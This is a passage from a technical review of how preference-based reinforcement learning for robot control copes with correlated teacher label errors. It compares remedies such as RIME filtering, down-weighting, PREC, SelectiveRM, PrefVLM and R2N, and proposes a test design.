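These teachers can disagree without any of them making a mistake. If one robot arm sits idle beside the button and another moves efficiently towards it from across the table, the first may earn more reward while the second takes better actions. A label that favours the second arm is an error in Li and colleagues' setup but could be correct in the other two. Which pairs are near-ties also depends on the teacher. If a task gives reward only on completion, any two failed segments tie in summed reward, but one may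 have much lower regret, so a near-tie error in one paper could be a serious error in another.

### When the same task isn't the same test

Tasks with the same name can differ between papers. For example, Taranovic and colleagues randomised the hand's starting position in Meta-World and removed the previous step's measurements from what the agent observes. Separately, McLean and colleagues found undocumented changes to the benchmark itself.

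Cho and colleagues' results show how much such details can matter. They ran CPL, an earlier method that trains the agent directly on preferences, on its original data and on data they generated. Among other changes, their data kept the steps after the robot had completed the task, which the original data left out. On the new data, CPL's success rate fell from 76% to 23% on Bin-Picking but rose from 25% to 64% on Button-Press. PPL's lead over CPL on Bin-Picking grew from 78% versus 76% on the original data to 84% versus 23% on the new data.

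If a denoising method works better in one paper than in another, the difference could come from the setup rather than the noise. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, but their results may not hold in a different version of the task.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Li and colleagues' returns can't show how much of the harm comes from wrong labels that RIME's filter missed, from correct labels that it discarded, or from which pairs were mislabeled. But a researcher who flips the labels knows which ones are wrong, and can use this to build four versions of RIME with the same warm start.

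| Version | Labels used for training |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | All labels as given |
| RIME | Whatever the filter keeps or flips |
| Repaired RIME | The same, but with every correct label that the filter dropped or flipped put back |
| Perfect filter | Only the correct labels |

The gap between the perfect filter and repaired RIME measures the harm from wrong labels that the filter missed, and the gap between repaired and ordinary RIME measures the harm from losing correct labels. If the filter only misses margin errors, RIME should do about as well as the unfiltered version. If it rejects correct labels instead, RIME should fall well below its repaired version and perhaps below the unfiltered one.

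Testing four noise types would help explain why some label errors do more damage than others. The first two would be uniform noise and margin noise. The third would flip labels on the pairs with the smallest true margins. If this does little harm while margin noise does a lot, the problem is that the learned margin picks out pairs that aren't really close. The fourth would match the true margins of the pairs that margin noise flips, but choose at random among all pairs with similar true margins. If it does as much harm as margin noise, the size of the true margins explains the damage. If it does less, targeting the reward model's uncertainty causes extra harm.

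Cheetah at 40% noise and Button-Press at 30% are good places to start, because both showed gaps far larger than their standard errors. Each condition should have 20 paired seeds. With a standard deviation of 100, typical of Cheetah, that would be enough to detect a gap of about 90 points 80% of the time, even if pairing didn't help. The researcher should fix all settings in advance, report return and success for every run, and record each preference pair's true margin, its learned margin and what the filter did with its label.

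This comes to 640 runs. Repeating them with a tenth of the labels, to see whether the label budget matters, would bring the total to 1,280. Li and colleagues' tables for RIME, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE already cover about 3,800 runs.

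## What helps when errors are correlated?

A filter that selects labels by their loss fails where most labels on similar pairs are wrong, because the model fits the wrong labels and assigns high loss to the correct ones. A better method needs information that those labels don't contain, such as which pairs confuse the teacher, who gave each label, or how a more careful judge would have answered. The remedies differ mainly in where they get this information and how likely it is to be available.

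### Giving less weight to confusing pairs

Li and colleagues tried the most direct remedy on Walker under similarity noise, which was to keep RIME but reduce or remove the loss on pairs of similar clips. This assumes that the researcher knows what kind of mistake the teacher makes. One version also used the true noise rate to decide how many pairs to train on, so at 20% noise it used the 80% least likely to be mislabelled. The other version always trained on the safest 50%, so it didn't need the rate.

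The version with the known rate beat plain RIME throughout, and keeping the safest half helped at 30% and 40% noise. Li and colleagues show these results for one task and one kind of noise, as learning curves without a table of returns.

The first version had a very large advantage. If the simulated teacher mislabels the closest 20% of pairs, dropping those pairs removes every wrong label and no correct ones. The result therefore measures how much RIME loses by not having a perfect filter, but not how well the remedy would work with a real teacher, whose errors nobody can locate so exactly.

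The second version is more realistic. It may have helped only when noise was high because at low noise it discards mostly correct labels. Keeping the safest half of 1,000 labels removes 100 wrong labels and 400 correct ones at 10% noise, but 400 wrong and 100 correct at 40%. Walker also needs few labels. RIME did well there with 500 error-free labels in Cheng and colleagues' runs, so losing half of 1,000 may do little harm. Losing half would probably do more harm on Hammer.

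The advantage of down-weighting over filtering by loss is that a pair's weight doesn't depend on its label. When most labels on similar pairs are wrong, down-weighting treats them all alike instead of favoring the majority label, so labels on other pairs determine the reward for those pairs.

It also depends on guessing correctly about the teacher. For example, the ten invented Cheetah pairs used earlier have two wrong labels under each noise type, and one could drop the pairs whose clips are closest in raw distance.

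| Actual noise type | Wrong labels left after dropping 2 pairs | Wrong labels left after dropping 5 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity, raw distance | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Similarity, embedding distance | 1 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Margin | 1 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Uniform, on average | 1.6 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Magnitude | 2 of 8 | 2 of 5 |

If the errors actually follow torque, dropping half the pairs doubles the noise rate from 20% to 40%.

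### Choosing pairs that the teacher can judge

It may be better not to collect unreliable labels in the first place. This conflicts with disagreement sampling and entropy sampling, which select pairs that the reward model can't yet rank, because some of those pairs will be hard for the teacher too.

The conflict can be put in numbers. Let $P$ be the reward model's probability that the first segment is better, and $f$ the teacher's flip rate on the pair. A label then provides

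$$I = H\bigl((1-2f)P + f\bigr) - H(f)$$

bits of information about the true preference, where $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$.

| Model's probability | Teacher's flip rate | Information in the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 50% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 2% | 0.38 bits |
| 50% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

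With an error-free teacher, the best pair is always the one that the model is least sure about. If the teacher's flip rate on that pair is 40%, though, a label on an easy pair that the model already ranks with 90% confidence is worth about 13 times as much. (This assumes that the learner knows the flip rates. A plain reward model trusts both labels equally, so the hard pair can do active harm.)

Reward models can disagree about a pair because they were trained on few similar clips, in which case a label is worth having. They can also disagree because the clips are nearly tied or because earlier labels on similar pairs conflict. One way to favour the first kind of disagreement is to require a minimum visible difference between the clips, then choose among the remaining pairs by disagreement or entropy. Among the ten invented pairs, 2 and 4 have almost the same learned margin (0.3 and 0.2)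 but raw distances of 5 and 20. The distance rule would exclude pair 2, whose true margin is 0.4, and send pair 4, whose true margin is 6, for labelling.

The same rule would reject two clips that differ only in whether the ball is in the goal, because their raw distance is small, even though a correct label would be very valuable. Li and colleagues' software can choose pairs at random, by disagreement, by entropy or by k-center, which spreads the queries over different behaviours. They don't compare these rules under correlated noise.

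A teacher can also be allowed to abstain, which removes guesses on pairs it recognises as hard. The option doesn't help when the teacher overlooks the ball in Soccer, because it then doesn't recognise the pair as hard. The Qwen models in Li and colleagues' experiments could abstain, yet even the largest mislabelled many Soccer pairs.

Another option is to keep the pair but show the teacher more, as Singh and colleagues did by drawing the robot's path onto the final image. They discarded pairs on which GPT-4o expressed no preference, so part of the gain in accuracy could come from GPT-4o answering a different set of pairs. The method requires knowing where the camera is, and they warn that the sketches are harder to produce when something blocks the view. It is still attractive because it corrects errors at the source and doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

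### Modelling the errors pair by pair

If the flip rate $f$ of every pair were known, the reward model could be trained without a filter. It would still predict the true preference $P$, but training would fit $Q = (1-2f)P + f$, the earlier formula for observed preferences, to the labels.

The correction automatically limits the influence of unreliable labels. A label that completely contradicts the model has a loss of at most $-\ln f$, where $f$ is the flip rate. This maximum is 3.9 at a flip rate of 2% and 0.9 at 40%. The correction also works above the 50% limit. At a flip rate of 60%, $Q$ equals $0.6 - 0.2P$, which falls as $P$ rises, so training treats each label as evidence for the opposite preference and recovers the right order.

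Finding $f$ is difficult because the labels reveal only $Q$, and several explanations can produce the same $Q$. If the teacher chooses the clip without the ball in the goal in 60% of labels, they may slightly prefer that clip, or they may want a goal but overlook the ball 60% of the time. More labels from the same teacher won't show which explanation is right.

Trusted labels on a sample of pairs could help estimate how often the original labels are flipped. But if 60 of 100 checked pairs of one confusing kind are mislabeled, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 50% to 70%. That is barely enough to tell whether to keep or invert the labels for that kind of pair, and every other kind needs its own sample.

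### Separating teachers with different standards

When several people give labels, a method can compare their answers. The trust values described earlier rate each teacher's overall reliability with one number. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* goes further with PREC, an offline method that groups users with similar preferences and trains one reward model and one policy for each group.

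PREC first trains an encoder, a network that turns each state and action into a list of numbers, to predict how the state will change at the next step. This training uses clips from all users but none of their labels. Each group of users then gets its own small network that turns those numbers into a reward. PREC assigns every user to the group whose reward best explains that user's labels, refits each group's reward, and repeats. Users outside a group also have a small influence on its reward, which keeps small groups from overfitting.

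Pooling makes the assignment fairly robust to random errors. Suppose two groups disagree about 20 of a user's clips, and each group's reward gives that group's answer a probability of 80%. If 28% of the user's answers are wrong, about 14 of the 20 match the right group and 6 match the other. The user's answers are then $4^{8}$, or about 65,000, times more likely under the right group's reward.

The experiments used 30 simulated users who weighted qualities such as stability and speed differently. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad, and the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels with a mixture of the five error types from *B-Pref*. With and without these errors, PREC's policies generally satisfied users better than policies trained on a single shared reward or on a separate reward for each user. Because the mixture included both uniform and correlated errors, the results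 can't show how PREC performs under either kind alone.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the encoder. Averaged over the four robots, mean user satisfaction was 0.652 for the full method, 0.631 without the small weight on outside users, and 0.589 without the encoder. The encoder never uses labels, so wrong labels can't distort the features it learns. Such an encoder could also help with a single teacher, although the rewards built on its features still have to fit the labels.

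Grouping users doesn't correct mistakes they all make. If all 30 users overlook the ball, no group's reward will account for it. If only 10 overlook it, PREC may treat their misperception as a preference, put them in their own group and train a policy that ignores the ball.

RLDHP, an earlier method that PREC outperformed, instead learns one reward from inconsistent labellers and constrains the network's internal representation to keep training stable. It was designed to handle diverse labellers rather than noise. According to Li and colleagues, its original experiments used the stochastic teacher, so it has been tested on errors that fall mainly on near-ties.

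### What language-model research offers

Reward models for language models have the same problem, because some texts are harder to judge than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, a method for errors that depend on the text being judged. It scores single responses rather than pairs.

SelectiveRM compares each recorded label $r_i$ with the model's predictions $\hat r_j$ for all the examples in a batch. The cost of matching label $i$ to prediction $j$ is

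$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the text and $\ell$ is the loss. A cheap match needs similar texts and a label that agrees with the prediction. The method finds the cheapest way to match a chosen share of the labels and leaves the rest out of that training step. A label that conflicts with the predictions for similar texts is expensive to match, so it tends to drop out.

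Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three data sets and measured the squared error on unmodified test labels. Lower is better.

| Method | Approach to errors | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | None | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction | Models one set of error rates for all texts | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-Teaching | Networks exchange small-loss labels | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
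| CSGN | Models errors that vary with the text | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| SelectiveRM | Drops labels that are expensive to match | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The Co-Teaching row is relevant to robotics because TREND adapts that method to three reward models. Co-Teaching's exchange of small-loss labels helped, but less than a third as much as SelectiveRM. Modelling error rates that vary with the text also worked much better than assuming one fixed set of error rates. Both results are consistent with the concern that methods designed for uniform noise fail to correct much of the damage from correlated errors.

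SelectiveRM may well do worse on a robot, for three reasons. It uses a frozen language model to measure how similar texts are, and continuous control has no equally well-tested measure of similarity. Pan and colleagues trained on fixed data sets, whereas PEBBLE's data change as the agent learns. SelectiveRM also worked best when the share of labels it kept was close to one minus the noise rate, and a real teacher's noise rate is unknown.

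A more basic problem is that SelectiveRM still assumes correct labels agree better with similar examples than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if errors follow regular patterns like those of correct labels. For example, if a teacher overlooks the ball in most clips near the goal, the wrong labels agree with one another and the correct ones look like exceptions. The comparison with similar examples also contributed less than the method's design suggests. A version that dropped labels without using text similarity achieved 84% to 90% of the full method's improvement over plain training.

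### Adding a second judge

Ghosh and colleagues' method, PrefVLM, combines labels from the image-scoring model LIV with a smaller number from people. It sorts LIV's labels with RIME's two thresholds, then asks people to label a random sample of the uncertain pairs that fall between them. It uses these human labels to train the reward model and two small layers added to LIV, which should improve LIV's later labels.

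The added layers also learn to predict which action the robot took between two successive images. Without this training, success rose at first and later fell. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the fall to LIV having learned only from clips of an agent that was still unskilled.

On five Meta-World tasks with five runs each, PrefVLM with 1,000 labels that the paper counts as human feedback matched or exceeded PEBBLE with 2,000. When PrefVLM reused an LIV already adapted to a related task, such as going from closing a window to opening one, 500 labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. These results are encouraging, and the correlated errors in these experiments came from a real model.

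Once the reward model has learned one of LIV's recurring mistakes, PrefVLM accepts the wrong labels and never asks a person about them. Having people also check a random sample of the accepted labels would help. If an error affects 5% of accepted labels, a sample of 100 will contain about five cases, and the reviewer may notice what they have in common, such as the ball being near the goal.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a version in which people labeled random pairs. It beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels but did worse than the full method. But this version also lacked the filter, so the comparison can't show whether checking random pairs is worse than checking uncertain ones.

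The agent's own behaviour is a much less reliable second judge. Besides drawing sketches, Singh and colleagues added a term to the reward model's loss that penalises a low learned return for the current agent:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[-\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\tau$ is an episode it produces and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. As written, the term raises the reward of whatever the agent currently does, effective or not, although Singh and colleagues intend it to keep the reward focused on effective behaviour.

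Label errors make this more dangerous. Suppose a Walker hops on one leg, and 60 of 100 labels correctly favour walking over hopping. With the reward for walking held fixed, the extra term ranks hopping above walking if its pull is more than 10 times the strongest pull a single label can have. If all 100 labels were correct, its pull would have to be more than 50 times as strong as that of a single label at its strongest. The term therefore has the most influence where wrong labels have already weakened the evidence. It could help if the agent has learned to walk and the labels are misleading.

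Singh and colleagues tested the extra term on its own only with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. With GPT-4o's labels, sketches and the extra term together raised success on Meta-World from below 50% to about 80%, but the more accurate labels may account for most of that gain. They also report a 27% gain in episode reward, which they define as the sum of the learned reward. The extra term raises that sum directly, so the increase is weak evidence that the robot did better.

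A teacher could also give a reason with each label. For example, "the ball is closer to the goal" indicates that the reward model should attribute the preference to the ball's position rather than the arm's speed. Reasons can also expose mistakes. In Li and colleagues' Soccer example, the simulator records where the ball is, so a program could have caught the error by checking the vision-language model's description of the image against that record. On a real robot, this check would need a separate sensor or a second observer. A teacher may also give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice.

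### Limiting what the reward model can use

A reward model can fit wrong labels more easily when it has many inputs. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in which most of the robot's inputs are irrelevant to the task.

R2N removes 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first layer of the reward model. Every 100 updates, it replaces the weakest fifth of the remaining connections with new ones, chosen where a change would affect the loss most. It does much the same in the agent's networks. Over time, more of the connections come from inputs that help predict the labels.

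Muslimani and colleagues tested R2N on five DeepMind Control tasks with random numbers added as extra inputs. In Cheetah, this raised the number of inputs from 17 to 171. Over 14 runs per condition, adding R2N to PEBBLE, SURF or RUNE significantly improved both the final return and the speed of learning in all 15 combinations of algorithm and task. Applying R2N to only the reward model or only the agent's networks worked less well on Cheetah.

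R2N ("Robust-to-Noise") addresses noise in the inputs. The scripted teacher always followed the true reward, and the researchers state that label errors are outside the scope of their work. R2N might still reduce the harm from scattered label errors, since Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs reduced how far noisy labels drove the agent from the training data.

R2N is unlikely to help with errors that follow a feature of the clips. If wrong labels depend on torque, connections from the torque inputs help the reward model predict those labels, so R2N will probably keep them. Someone who knew that torque was irrelevant could remove it by hand, but on Cheetah, torque probably also carries information about speed.

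### Which errors has each remedy faced?

| Remedy | Label errors in continuous-control experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Giving less weight to similar pairs | Simulated similarity noise, on Walker only |
| RLDHP | Stochastic teacher, with most errors on near-ties |
| PREC | A mixture of uniform and correlated errors |
| Trust value for each teacher | Teachers who guess or tend to pick the worse segment |
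| Human checks in PrefVLM | LIV's own errors |
| Path sketches with the extra agent term | GPT-4o's own errors |
| Extra agent term alone | None |
| TREND | Uniform noise and one vision-language model's errors |
| SARA | Human labels with added uniform noise |
| R2N | None |

Only the first remedy in the table has been tested on one of Li and colleagues' noise types. The experiments with vision-language models are more realistic, but they don't include uniform noise at the same rate for comparison. If a method succeeds there, it may handle correlated errors well, or the model's errors may have fallen mostly on pairs that hardly mattered.
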